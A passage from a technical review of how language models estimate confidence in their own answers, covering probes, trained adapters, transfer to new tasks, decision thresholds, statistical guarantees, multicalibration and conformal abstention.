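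The sentence embeddings matched the probe even though they contain nothing from inside the answering model, so the probe's performance is not evidence that the model knows anything about its own reliability. But the probe used only final-layer features, and earlier layers could contain more information. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly found that, after controlling for information in the question, the model's own awareness contributed much less to detectors of false answers in general than earlier work had reported.

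Comparing several answers to the same question is a more direct test, because the question's difficulty is the same for all of them. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to predict errors in mathematics solutions, then had models attempt 50 problems five times each. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both right and wrong attempts. On these, the probe's average predicted error probability was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones, so it detected something about the individual attempt. The difference was similar for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B but very small for Qwen2.5-14B (0.50 against 0.45). A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed no detectable difference, though only 14 problems had mixed results.

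The same probes were of little use for choosing among attempts at a problem. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to pick one of 12 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B, its choice was right 62% of the time, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did no better than a random choice (70% against 72%). A perfect choice would have been right about 90% of the time, since at least one of the 12 attempts was right on about 90% of the problems. Yet the 3B model's probe had an AUROC of 0.953 across different problems. Most of that must come from distinguishing between problems rather than between attempts at the same problem, although the probe was also at a disadvantage because it had learned from greedy solutions and had to choose among sampled ones.

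Similarly, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe at the end of the prompt, before the forecasting model had reasoned or answered, had an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the probe that used the reasoning. The prompts contained news articles, and the model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer but only 26% to 33% when they didn't. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the articles looked sufficient. It could also be detecting an answer the model had already reached, because a larger model from the same family gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions when forced to answer without reasoning.

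A trained confidence therefore seems to depend on both the question and the answer, with the question contributing a large share, often more than the answer does. The confidence is good enough for deciding which questions to send to a person, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two answers to the same question. An operator who wants to use it that way should test it separately.

### Whether a model knows its own answers best

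The term "self-assessed confidence" suggests that the model has inside information about its own answers. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing for such privileged access by checking whether the model can assess itself better than another model can with the same outside information.

Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, trained on graded answers from LLaMA-2 7B, predicted LLaMA-2's errors with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 did. Good confidence estimates therefore don't require access to the answering model's internal states. Those states could still contain extra information, because Mistral is the stronger model and its advantage may come from being able to answer more of the questions correctly.

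Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found the same pattern in larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions, and Qwen was better at judging both models' answers. To remove the advantage of knowing more answers, they hid the answers and asked only whether a model would get the question right. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence because Llama was right on 78.3% of MMLU. Always predicting success would have done about as well, and a predictor with a little self-knowledge might not have stood out.

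Their main experiment is more convincing. They trained one LoRA adapter on Qwen3-8B to judge answers from eight models, with the name of the answering model in the prompt. On Qwen3-8B's own answers, this general judge had an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.835 for an adapter trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. On Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight models, its AUROC was 0.876, against 0.853 for an adapter trained specifically on Phi-3-mini's answers. The general judge was trained on eight times as many graded answers, which may account for some of its lead. Even so, a developer with grades for several models would probably do better to pool them than to train a separate judge for each.

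The general judge seems to rely mainly on subject knowledge. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name from the prompt lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Adding the chosen option to the question raised the judge's accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for the single-model adapters. The wording of the full response helped further, so the judge also learned from how models phrase right and wrong answers.

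Evidence for some inside information comes from probes that see only the question. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took a model's hidden state $h$ at the end of each question, before it had written anything. They averaged the states for questions it went on to answer correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and incorrectly ($\mu_{\text{false}}$), and scored new questions along the line between the two averages:

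$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the averages. On TriviaQA, where they trained it, this score was slightly worse than a classifier on OpenAI's text embeddings. On new kinds of factual question it was clearly better. Its lead over the best alternative was 5 to 18 AUROC points for naming the country a city is in, and 10 to 22 for the birth years of notable people. The embeddings apparently captured which trivia topics the model was bad at, which was little help elsewhere, while the hidden states contained something more general.

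This shows that hidden states contain more than those embeddings, but another language model's hidden states might contain just as much. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking states from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B after each had read a question, and training probes on each model's states to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Over all questions, a model's own states predicted its correctness little or no better than another model's states did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that detected one model's success would usually predict another's.

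Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they still had no advantage in mathematics. A plausible explanation is that models of similar size remember different facts but have difficulty with the same calculations.

The advantage on factual questions is real but small, closing only about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC of 1. In a version of the experiment that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the published gains for TriviaQA imply AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.61 for the models' own states, even at the best layer. Part of the advantage may also come from a correlation in the training data that lowers the outside probe's score. The two models usually succeeded or failed together during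 training, but on these questions one always succeeds where the other fails. This explanation still requires hidden states to contain information specific to one model, but some of that information may be about the other model's success.

A model may carry more information about its own behaviour than about whether its answers are correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, in every model family tested, a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. This finding doesn't conflict with the weak results on correctness, because it concerns how a model tends to behave rather than whether its answers are right.

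"Self-assessed" can then mean that the assessment uses the model's own weights and an adapter trained on that model's graded answers. It should not suggest that the model has reliable internal information, which other models lack, about whether it is right. Using the same model is mainly convenient and saves compute, since it is already loaded and an activated adapter can reuse its cache. A stronger model, if available, may well assess the answers more accurately.

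These results may seem to contradict IBM's warning that its certainty adapter is valid only for answers from its own base model. They don't, because a judge can rank another model's answers well and still be miscalibrated for them. Suppose the right answers of two models look alike to the judge, and so do their wrong answers, but the first model has accuracy $a$ and the second $a'$. If $c$ is the correct confidence for an answer from the first model, Bayes' rule gives the correct confidence $c'$ for an answer that looks the same from the second:

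$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}.$$

If the first model is right 60% of the time and the second 80%, a confidence of 0.70 should become 0.86. Without this correction, AUROC doesn't change, but every confidence is too low. Platt scaling can make the correction, which only adds a constant to the log-odds. Real models differ in more than accuracy, so the correction has to be based on graded answers from the new model, not on the two accuracies alone.

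### New subjects, formats and tasks

The adapters from Kapoor and colleagues transferred well to new subjects. Their training data contained almost no social science, yet their confidence estimates on MMLU were about as good in the social sciences as in the other three groups of subjects. Their confidence also had no consistent relationship with the length of the reference answer, which is an improvement on raw token probability.

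Transfer between answer formats was harder. Kapoor and colleagues trained adapters on multiple-choice questions and tested them on free-text answers, and also did the reverse. The adapters often beat untrained self-judgement in both directions, but going from multiple choice to free text was harder. A probe trained on multiple choice did not transfer well to free text, but the adapter did, and it even outperformed a probe trained on free text. A developer who has only multiple-choice grades can therefore start with them, though a product that writes free text should have some free-text grades for testing.

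On SelfAware, a dataset that includes questions with no known answer, the adapter gave the unanswerable questions lower confidence than untrained methods did, while staying calibrated on the answerable ones. That confidence may still be too high. If a grader counts every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, the calibrated confidence for those questions is zero, and even 40% would be badly overconfident.

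Programming problems were a tougher test, because the training data contained no code. These are the results on the 62 easy problems, with the temperature for each method fitted on the original, non-programming data:

| Model | Correct programs | ECE, untrained | ECE, adapter | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 of 62 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 62 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
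| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 of 62 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

Ranking improved for all three models, but calibration improved for only one and became slightly worse for the others. An ECE of 0.561 for a model that is right 21% of the time means its confidence was mostly far too high. The AUROC for LLaMA-2 is very uncertain because it depends on the ranking of only two correct programs.

Xiao and colleagues, using far more data, also found that the ranking of answers transferred better than the confidence values. Their general judge, trained on MMLU answers, had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, practically the same as the 0.895 of an adapter trained on TriviaQA. Its ECE was 0.105, against 0.023 for that adapter. Recalibrating the judge with 5% of the TriviaQA answers, roughly 700, lowered its ECE to 0.031.

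Training on graded answers from the new task can also repair calibration when the untrained model already ranks its answers well. On Spider, where a model turns questions into database queries, Llama-3.1-8B's untrained self-judgement had an AUROC of 0.891 but an ECE of 0.352. Xiao and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B adapter on Llama's graded queries. With the adapter, AUROC rose only to 0.901, while ECE fell to 0.028.

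In forecasting, the probe remained better calibrated than stated confidence on news sources it had not been trained on. On the original test, its ECE was 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. The figures were 0.064 and 0.089 on questions from Sky Sports, and 0.140 and 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera. Both methods were worse on Al Jazeera, where the probe's ECE was more than three times its original value, so a user who relied on the original figure would have overestimated how well calibrated the probe was.

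The method also worked on two GLM models that had received no forecasting training, with a new probe for each. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's ECE was 0.054, compared with 0.287 for the model's stated confidence. On GLM-4.5-Air, the values were 0.102 and 0.255. These results show that the method can be repeated on other models, but not that a trained probe can be moved from one model to another.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* also tests reasoning models in mathematics. It trains probes on ordinary MATH problems, tests them on 580 responses to harder competition problems, and compares them with the best method that uses no hidden states. For Qwen3-8B, the probe raised AUROC from 0.752 to 0.894 and lowered ECE from 0.270 to 0.083. For a version trained with the DCPO recipe, the probe still ranked answers better (AUROC 0.929 against 0.865), but its ECE was worse than that of recalibrated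 stated confidence (0.143 against 0.125).

Confidence training transfers much less well from facts to mathematics than from easier to harder mathematics. None of the methods from Cencerrado and colleagues, including their TriviaQA score, could predict success well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score stopped improving on trivia after 2,560 examples, but on GSM8K it stayed near chance however many trivia questions they used. A product that handles both kinds of question therefore needs a graded set that contains both.

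### Errors that look like knowledge from the inside

Some wrong answers come from the same internal process as right ones, which leaves confidence training little information for telling them apart. For example, a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may say he was born there, recalling the answer as easily as a correct one, though he was born in Honolulu.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how common association-driven errors are. They had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements, then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the output changed more than it did on average for correct answers. These made up 1,406 of the 8,787 errors, or 16%. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, the share was about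 29%. A product whose users ask mostly about well-known people and places may therefore have a higher share of these errors than a test on obscure facts.

Existing detectors separated association-driven errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Some overlap between association-driven errors and correct answers was expected, because the sorting selects errors that depend on the subject about as strongly as correct answers do. But interventions on other parts of the network, which were not used in the sorting, also affected these errors and correct answers similarly.

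When Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to decline questions it would get wrong, it learned to decline 82% of the ordinary errors but only 33% of the association-driven ones. They trained only refusals, so an adapter trained to estimate confidence in a finished answer might do somewhat better. A different model might also help if it has learned different associations. Training on more graded answers seems less promising, because association-driven errors and correct answers look alike in the hidden states.

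On an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe by Subhnil and colleagues gave a confidence of at least 0.5 to 81% of solutions ruined by one bad step. It gave confidence that high to a nearly equal share, within two percentage points, of solutions to problems that the model had almost no chance of solving from the start, which were the most common kind of failure. This result also counts against the idea that such probes only detect hard questions, because a probe that did so reliably would have given these solutions low confidence. None of the team's individual probes located the bad step better than a rule that used only the solution's length and guessed a late step.

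Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, add another difficulty because an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later step. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested a simplified version of this with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the model's answer at an earlier step with a wrong one and let the model continue. A linear probe detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, including one with extended reasoning. But the same probe was near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

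Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect the replacement, not the final outcome, so the hidden states may still have contained information about the outcome. But their finding shows that a signal that something is wrong can't substitute for confidence in the outcome, because the model may correct the error or continue without correcting it. An agent's confidence adapter therefore needs grades for the outcomes of whole tasks, which are slower and more expensive to collect than grades for single answers.

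### When somebody fine-tunes the base model again

If a developer later fine-tunes the base model for a new task, the grades used to train the confidence adapter go out of date, and the hidden states the adapter reads change.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects confidence scores that need no training, such as token probability and agreement between samples. It tested 216 combinations of six models, three tasks and twelve scores. It measured output quality with each task's usual metric and evaluated the confidence scores by their prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if the confidence ranks outputs perfectly by quality and 0 if it does no better than chance. The paper calls this calibration, but in this report's terms it is closer to AUROC than to ECE.

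The ratio fell in 112 combinations and rose in 104, and 90 of the changes were statistically significant. It dropped by as much as 0.290 from one epoch (one pass over the training data) to the next. Stopping training one epoch earlier or later could therefore change how useful a confidence score was, even if the answers were about equally good.

The nearly even split between better and worse is probably misleading, though. The changes for token probability and token entropy are nearly equal and opposite, for example +0.209 and −0.208 for the BART model on translation. Entropy is high when a model is unsure, so this pattern would appear if the analysis had treated high entropy as high confidence. Some of the reported declines would then be improvements, and some of the reported improvements would be declines. Token probability doesn't have this problem, and its ranking improved in 13 of 18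 combinations and got worse in five, four of them in mathematics. Fine-tuning clearly changes these scores a lot, but the direction may be more predictable than the nearly even split implies.

The likely cause is that fine-tuning raises the probability of most outputs, whether or not they have improved. Outputs can gain probability just by resembling the training data. After fine-tuning, the AUROC of token probability on TruthfulQA questions fell from 0.687 to 0.553 for Qwen2.5-14B and rose from 0.399 to 0.517 for Gemma-2-9B.

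These experiments did not include a trained confidence adapter, which might hold up better or worse. The adapter depends on features that fine-tuning changes, so a developer should assume its calibration is out of date after any change to the base weights. The first step is to grade a few hundred answers from the new model. Refitting the scale and shift may be enough if AUROC has not fallen; otherwise, the adapter needs training on new graded answers.

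Another option is to keep the old base model and its adapter as a separate judge that reads the new model's answers. The results on judging other models' answers suggest that the judge could still rank the new model's answers well, though its calibration would need checking. The judge's weights would stay fixed, but this setup requires running a second model and loses the shared cache.

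## What better confidence guarantees and what it does not

Confidence training that leaves every answer unchanged does not reduce the error rate. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right will still get 300 wrong, however good its confidence scores become. The scores help only if someone acts on them, for example by withholding a doubtful answer or sending the question to a person.

How much confidence scores help depends on more than calibration. Suppose models A and B give the same 1,000 answers, 700 of them right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives 500 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 475 of those are right. It gives the other 500 a confidence of 0.45, and 225 of those are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated. If an operator shows only the answers with a confidence above 0.5, users of A see all 1,000 answers, including 300 errors. Users of B see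 500 answers, including 25 errors, but miss 225 correct answers.

*Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) calls it a common misconception that calibration helps with selective prediction, which means choosing which answers to withhold. The paper is right that calibration alone doesn't rank the doubtful answers last, as model A shows, but calibration does help an operator choose a confidence threshold for withholding answers. If model B reported 0.99 and 0.80 instead of 0.95 and 0.45, its ranking would be the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would let every answer through.

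### When to answer, abstain or pass the question on

The right threshold depends on the cost of errors. Let a right answer be worth $G$, let a wrong one cost $L$, and let no answer be worth zero. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right is worth $pG - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right answer earns, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scale on which a right answer earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$, so the threshold is $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.85$, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

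Often a person or a stronger model can take the question instead. If that helper is right with probability $r$ and costs $k$ per question, passing the question on is worth

$$v = rG - (1-r)L - k.$$

When $v$ is positive, passing on is better than abstaining, and the model should answer only if $p > (L+v)/(G+L)$. Take $G = 1$, $L = 9$, and a person who is right 95% of the time and costs 0.2 per question. Then $v$ is 0.3 and the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.93. These are the total values over the 1,000 questions:

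| Policy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Answer or abstain, by the rule | 0 | 250 |
| Answer or pass on, by the rule | 300 | 400 |

The rule protects the operator from heavy losses with either model, because both are calibrated, but the person has to handle every question with model A and only half of them with model B. The calculation assumes that the person is equally accurate on every question. People may do worse on questions that are hard for the model, so an operator should measure the person's accuracy on the questions that would reach them.

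Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor guide to how well decisions based on a model's confidence will turn out. If a model reports 0.95 for answers that are right 85% of the time, its ECE is 0.10, but a threshold of 0.5 still leads to the right decisions because both numbers are above it. A model that reports 0.52 for answers that are right 48% of the time has an ECE of only 0.04, but every decision is wrong because the two numbers are on opposite sides of the threshold. Tomov and colleagues found that ECE was mostly uncorrelated with how much recalibration improved results on four datasets. The extra loss from acting on the uncorrected probabilities instead of the corrected ones was a better predictor.

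Their results also show that calibration can prevent losses without making a system useful. In one test, Gemma 3 4B had to answer or abstain on each question in SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. Recalibration raised its score from −0.20 to about zero, which it could also get by never answering. On the easier TriviaQA questions, its score rose from 0.18 to 0.22.

A developer who doesn't yet know how harmful errors will be can test confidence at many thresholds. *BAS* (2026) scores a model's answer-or-abstain decisions over the full range of risk tolerances, and shows that truthful confidence gives the highest expected score. The score can also give more weight to strict thresholds when errors are dangerous.

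An ordinary program should apply the confidence threshold, because models do so unreliably. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, as it should, but they also failed to abstain when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. On two very difficult tests, their scores fell below zero. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained more often when its confidence was low. Without any instruction, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 67.5%. When the prompt gave it a threshold, its confidence affected its decisions too strongly, so it abstained too often at very low confidence and answered too often above 50%.

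### What a graded sample guarantees

The cost rule works only if answers with a confidence of 0.95 really are right about 95% of the time, and a test can confirm this only to a limited precision. Suppose a developer grades $n$ fresh answers from one confidence group. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

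To make the same promise for ten groups at once, the developer divides $\delta$ by ten. With $\delta = 0.05$, the limits are:

| Graded answers in each group | One group | Ten groups at once |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 points | 12.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 5.5 points |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 3.9 points |
| 20,000 | 1.0 point | 1.2 points |

Grading ten times as many answers makes the limit only about three times as tight. If 180 of 200 answers are right, the inequality allows a true accuracy anywhere from 80.4% to 99.6%. An exact binomial calculation narrows this to about 85% to 94%, which is still wide for someone whose threshold is 0.9.

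Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove a limit that tightens when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. For ten groups of 2,000 answers, the limit is 2.7 points for a group that is 95% right, compared with 3.9 in the table. With 200 answers per group, it is 15.1 points, which is looser than Hoeffding's.

These guarantees hold only if the developer tests on answers that they did not use to train the adapter, fit the temperature or choose the groups. An adapter may have memorised its training answers, so testing on them would make it look more reliable than it is. The graded answers must also come from a random sample of the kind of questions users will ask, and the grades must be correct.

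The developer must choose the groups before looking at the grades. Suppose twenty groups all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer grades 200 answers in each. By chance, the highest measured accuracy among the groups will be about 76% on average. A developer who reports only that group will overstate its accuracy even though every grade is correct.

Stopping early causes a similar problem. The limits in the table assume that the number of graded answers is fixed in advance, but a developer who keeps grading until the result looks good is more likely to stop at a lucky moment. Gupta and colleagues provide a limit that holds at every sample size at once, so the developer can stop at any time, but it is much wider. For ten groups of 2,000 answers, it is about 6.4 points for a group that is 95% right, compared with 2.7 points when the sample size is fixed in advance.

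Fixed groups can still be badly chosen. If confidence is divided into ten equal intervals and a model states at least 95% for nearly every answer, almost all the answers fall into one group. Gupta and colleagues analyse a better procedure, which uses a small part of the graded set to place the boundaries so that each group gets about the same number of answers, and uses the rest to measure each group's accuracy.

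Their paper also shows why grouping is necessary. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling never map two different confidences to the same value. Gupta and colleagues prove that no correction of this kind can guarantee calibration for every possible distribution of questions, even with unlimited graded answers. A continuous score such as 0.7312 may occur only once, so nobody can measure how often answers with exactly that score are right.

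Temperature scaling can still work well in practice despite the proof. Accuracy usually changes gradually with confidence, so a developer can use answers at 0.72 and 0.74 to estimate the accuracy of answers at 0.73. But that is an assumption about the data, and a guarantee without it requires rounding the scores to a limited number of values. A developer can fit a temperature first and round afterwards. IBM's certainty adapter already outputs only ten values, so a developer can measure the accuracy at each one directly.

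### Why there is no guarantee for a single answer

A confidence of 0.7 describes a group of answers, and grading more answers cannot make it a guarantee about any one of them. Suppose every answer in a group has a 70% chance of being right. Now suppose instead that the model always answers the same 70% of the questions correctly and the other 30% incorrectly. If no question occurs twice, graded samples from the two cases look the same, but the probability of a correct answer to a particular question is 0.7 in the first case and either 0 or 1 in the second.

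A method that guarantees an interval containing the true probability for each question must work in both situations, so its intervals have to contain 0.7 and, for most questions, 0 or 1 as well. Gupta and colleagues, building on earlier work by Barber, show that such intervals can't become narrow. At the 95% level, there are always distributions for which their average width is at least 0.45, however many graded answers the method uses.

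With greedy decoding, real models are close to the second situation, because they give the same answer each time and that answer is either right or wrong. A model that answers "James Monroe, 30%" when asked to name the third US president is wrong every time. A doctor or lawyer with a single case can still use a 30% confidence as evidence, like the error rate of a laboratory test, but can't treat it as a property of the case.

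### Averages can hide weak groups

A model's confidence can be calibrated overall but wrong for particular kinds of question. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.8, and 800 are right. The answers are calibrated as a group. But if 800 of them are about history and 200 about medicine, the model could be right on 700 of the history questions (0.875) and only 100 of the medical ones (0.5). Someone who asks only medical questions would then get a confidence that is 30 percentage points too high. Similarly, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe how a model's confidence could be consistently too low for state capitals and too high for citations to academic papers, yet still be calibrated overall.

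Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each of a chosen set of groups, at every confidence level:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{question in group } g) = p.$$

The groups may overlap, so a question can count as both mathematics and school-level. A simple algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, giving more weight to combinations with more questions. It shifts the confidence scores in that combination by the measured gap, then repeats the search. Each shift that corrects a large enough gap lowers the Brier score on the graded set, so the process eventually stops.

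In the example, replacing a confidence of 0.8 with 0.875 for history and 0.5 for medicine lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.138. At a threshold of 0.7, the operator would also now withhold the medical answers, 100 of them wrong and 100 right.

Detommaso and colleagues formed groups in two ways. They clustered similar questions, or they asked a language model yes-or-no questions such as whether a prompt was about mathematics. The starting confidence was the model's untrained self-judgement. The table gives the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy for some MMLU topics, averaged over several models:

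| Topic | Uncorrected | Two-parameter scaling | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Scaling with two parameters, the same for every topic, produced most of the improvement. Over all of MMLU, it reduced the Brier score from 0.305 to 0.228, compared with 0.225 for multicalibration. Multicalibration helped noticeably in security but very little in law. Calibration remained poor in religion, where the squared gap of 0.064 corresponds to a typical error of about 25 percentage points.

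These modest gains require more graded answers. Twenty separate groups with ten confidence levels make 200 combinations, and 200 graded answers for each would total 40,000. With fewer answers, the algorithm fits chance variation. The original algorithm had a Brier score of 0.252 on MMLU, worse than simple corrections that ignored the groups. Detommaso and colleagues lowered the score to 0.225 by correcting larger sets of answers at a time and stopping when results on a separate validation set stopped improving.

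The method also protects only the groups on the list. If the list omits questions about drug doses, confidence can still be wrong for them. The system must also assign each new question to its groups during use, which may require extra calls to a language model. For a product with a few important categories, it is simpler to grade several hundred answers in each category and check the categories separately.

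### Guaranteeing an error rate by abstaining

Some operators need a limit on errors more than they need an accurate number for each answer. Conformal abstention provides one by choosing the threshold from graded data. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, take $n$ graded questions and count the wrong answers $k$ that the system would show at each threshold. They use the lowest threshold at which

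$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable error rate. With 1,000 graded questions and a limit of 5%, the system may show at most 49 wrong answers. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but then the system has to abstain more often. Model B can meet the 5% limit by answering only the 500 questions where its confidence is 0.95. Model A's confidence scores don't distinguish between its answers, so it can meet the limit only by answering nothing. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measured confidence by how well several sampled answers agreed, but the procedure works with any score, including one from a trained adapter. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) points out that the procedure changes the decision to abstain but doesn't change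 the model's outputs.

The error rate in this guarantee is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 49 wrong meets the 5% limit, although almost half of the answers users see are wrong. Users usually want a limit on errors among the answers shown. That is harder to guarantee, because raising the threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones, so that error rate doesn't always fall. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) offers guarantees for both how often the model answers and how often its answers are correct. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the model's answers were correct, the best result among the methods compared.

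The basic guarantee is also an average over many possible graded sets, but a developer has only one, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a second limit on the error rate that holds for a single graded set with a chosen probability. For 1,000 questions and a target of 5%, the true error rate is at most about 8.8% with 95% probability. A developer who needs 5% with that probability has to choose a stricter target or grade more questions.

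Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, shows that meeting such guarantees with small samples can mean withholding many correct answers. He required the system to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to let through at most half of the wrong answers to answerable ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold on ordinary token probability met both limits but kept only 5 of 16 correct answers. Adding a second threshold, on a probe that detected unanswerable questions, kept 12 of 16. With only 16 correct answers, the size of this improvement is very uncertain.

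For Qwen2.5-3B, the system answered only one of the 28 unanswerable questions (3.6%) in the sample used for the guarantee. But the upper limit on the true rate was 16%, so the system just missed its target. Wagner notes that choosing a target because it passed would void the guarantee, which rules out raising the target to 16% after seeing this result.

He also repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data for each model. Llama-3.1-8B met both limits with the required certainty in 68 splits, and Gemma 2 2B did in 18. When a model passed, the guarantee usually held on separate test questions. The models never exceeded the limit for unanswerable questions, and they exceeded the limit for wrong answers in at most 5.6% of the passing splits.

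Questions with false premises are especially difficult. Wagner tested models on CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, about a quarter of which contain a false premise. Token probability separated these questions from sound ones with AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.58, and untrained self-judgement reached 0.54 to 0.58. Probes on the hidden states did better, at 0.69 to 0.73. With these probes, four of five models could be guaranteed to answer at most 15% of the questions with false premises, but they then answered no more than a quarter of the sound questions. A developer who expects such questions should include them in the graded set and decide in advance what counts as a correct reply.

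### When the questions change

All these guarantees depend on new questions resembling the graded ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, but its confidence is the same for both. If three quarters of the graded questions are easy, the calibrated confidence is 0.8. If three quarters of the questions in use are hard, its confidence will still be 0.8, but only 60% of its answers will be right. The measured failures on new subjects and tasks show that such shifts can be large.

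If only the mix of questions has changed, a developer can correct for it without new grades. In the example, giving each hard question in the graded set a weight of 3 and each easy one a weight of 1/3 produces the right accuracy of 60%. The developer may be able to estimate the weights from users' ungraded questions. Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee for such weights, but it becomes much weaker as the weights become more unequal, because a few graded answers then determine most of the result.

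Reweighting can't help with a type of question that is missing from the graded set. It also fails if the same questions now have different correct answers, for example because a new president has taken office. In either case, the developer needs new grades.

Another response is to keep adjusting the threshold as users report errors. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does this with only partial feedback and without assuming that the questions come from a fixed distribution. The gap between its error rate and the target shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\ln H / T}$, where $H$ is the number of candidate rules and $T$ is the number of questions so far. With 100 rules, this is about 0.07 after 1,000 questions and 0.02 after 10,000, before multiplying by a constant. The guarantee covers the long-run average, so the error rate can still exceed the target for a while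 after a sudden change. It also requires feedback, which may arrive late, or not at all if users can't recognise a wrong answer.

Calibration is harder to guarantee when people choose questions to cause errors. Of the 500 answers that Model B gives with a confidence of 0.95, 25 are wrong. Someone who can query the system and check its answers will find a wrong one after about twenty attempts on average, and can then keep sending that question. Every answer this person then gets is wrong and has a confidence of 0.95, even though the model is perfectly calibrated on ordinary questions.

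Detommaso and colleagues say their guarantees don't hold for prompts designed to defeat the system. Danilevsky and colleagues also warn that IBM's certainty scores may be surprising on individual examples from red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures. Adding known attacks to the graded set can help against similar ones, but an attacker can look for others. So where a wrong answer could do serious harm and users may be hostile, an operator needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on confidence, such as a person who approves every important action.

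### Graders that share the model's mistakes

A grader's errors distort both the training and the test. Grading more answers in the same way makes the test result more precise but does not correct those errors. If the grader is another language model, it may also have learned the same falsehoods as the model it grades.

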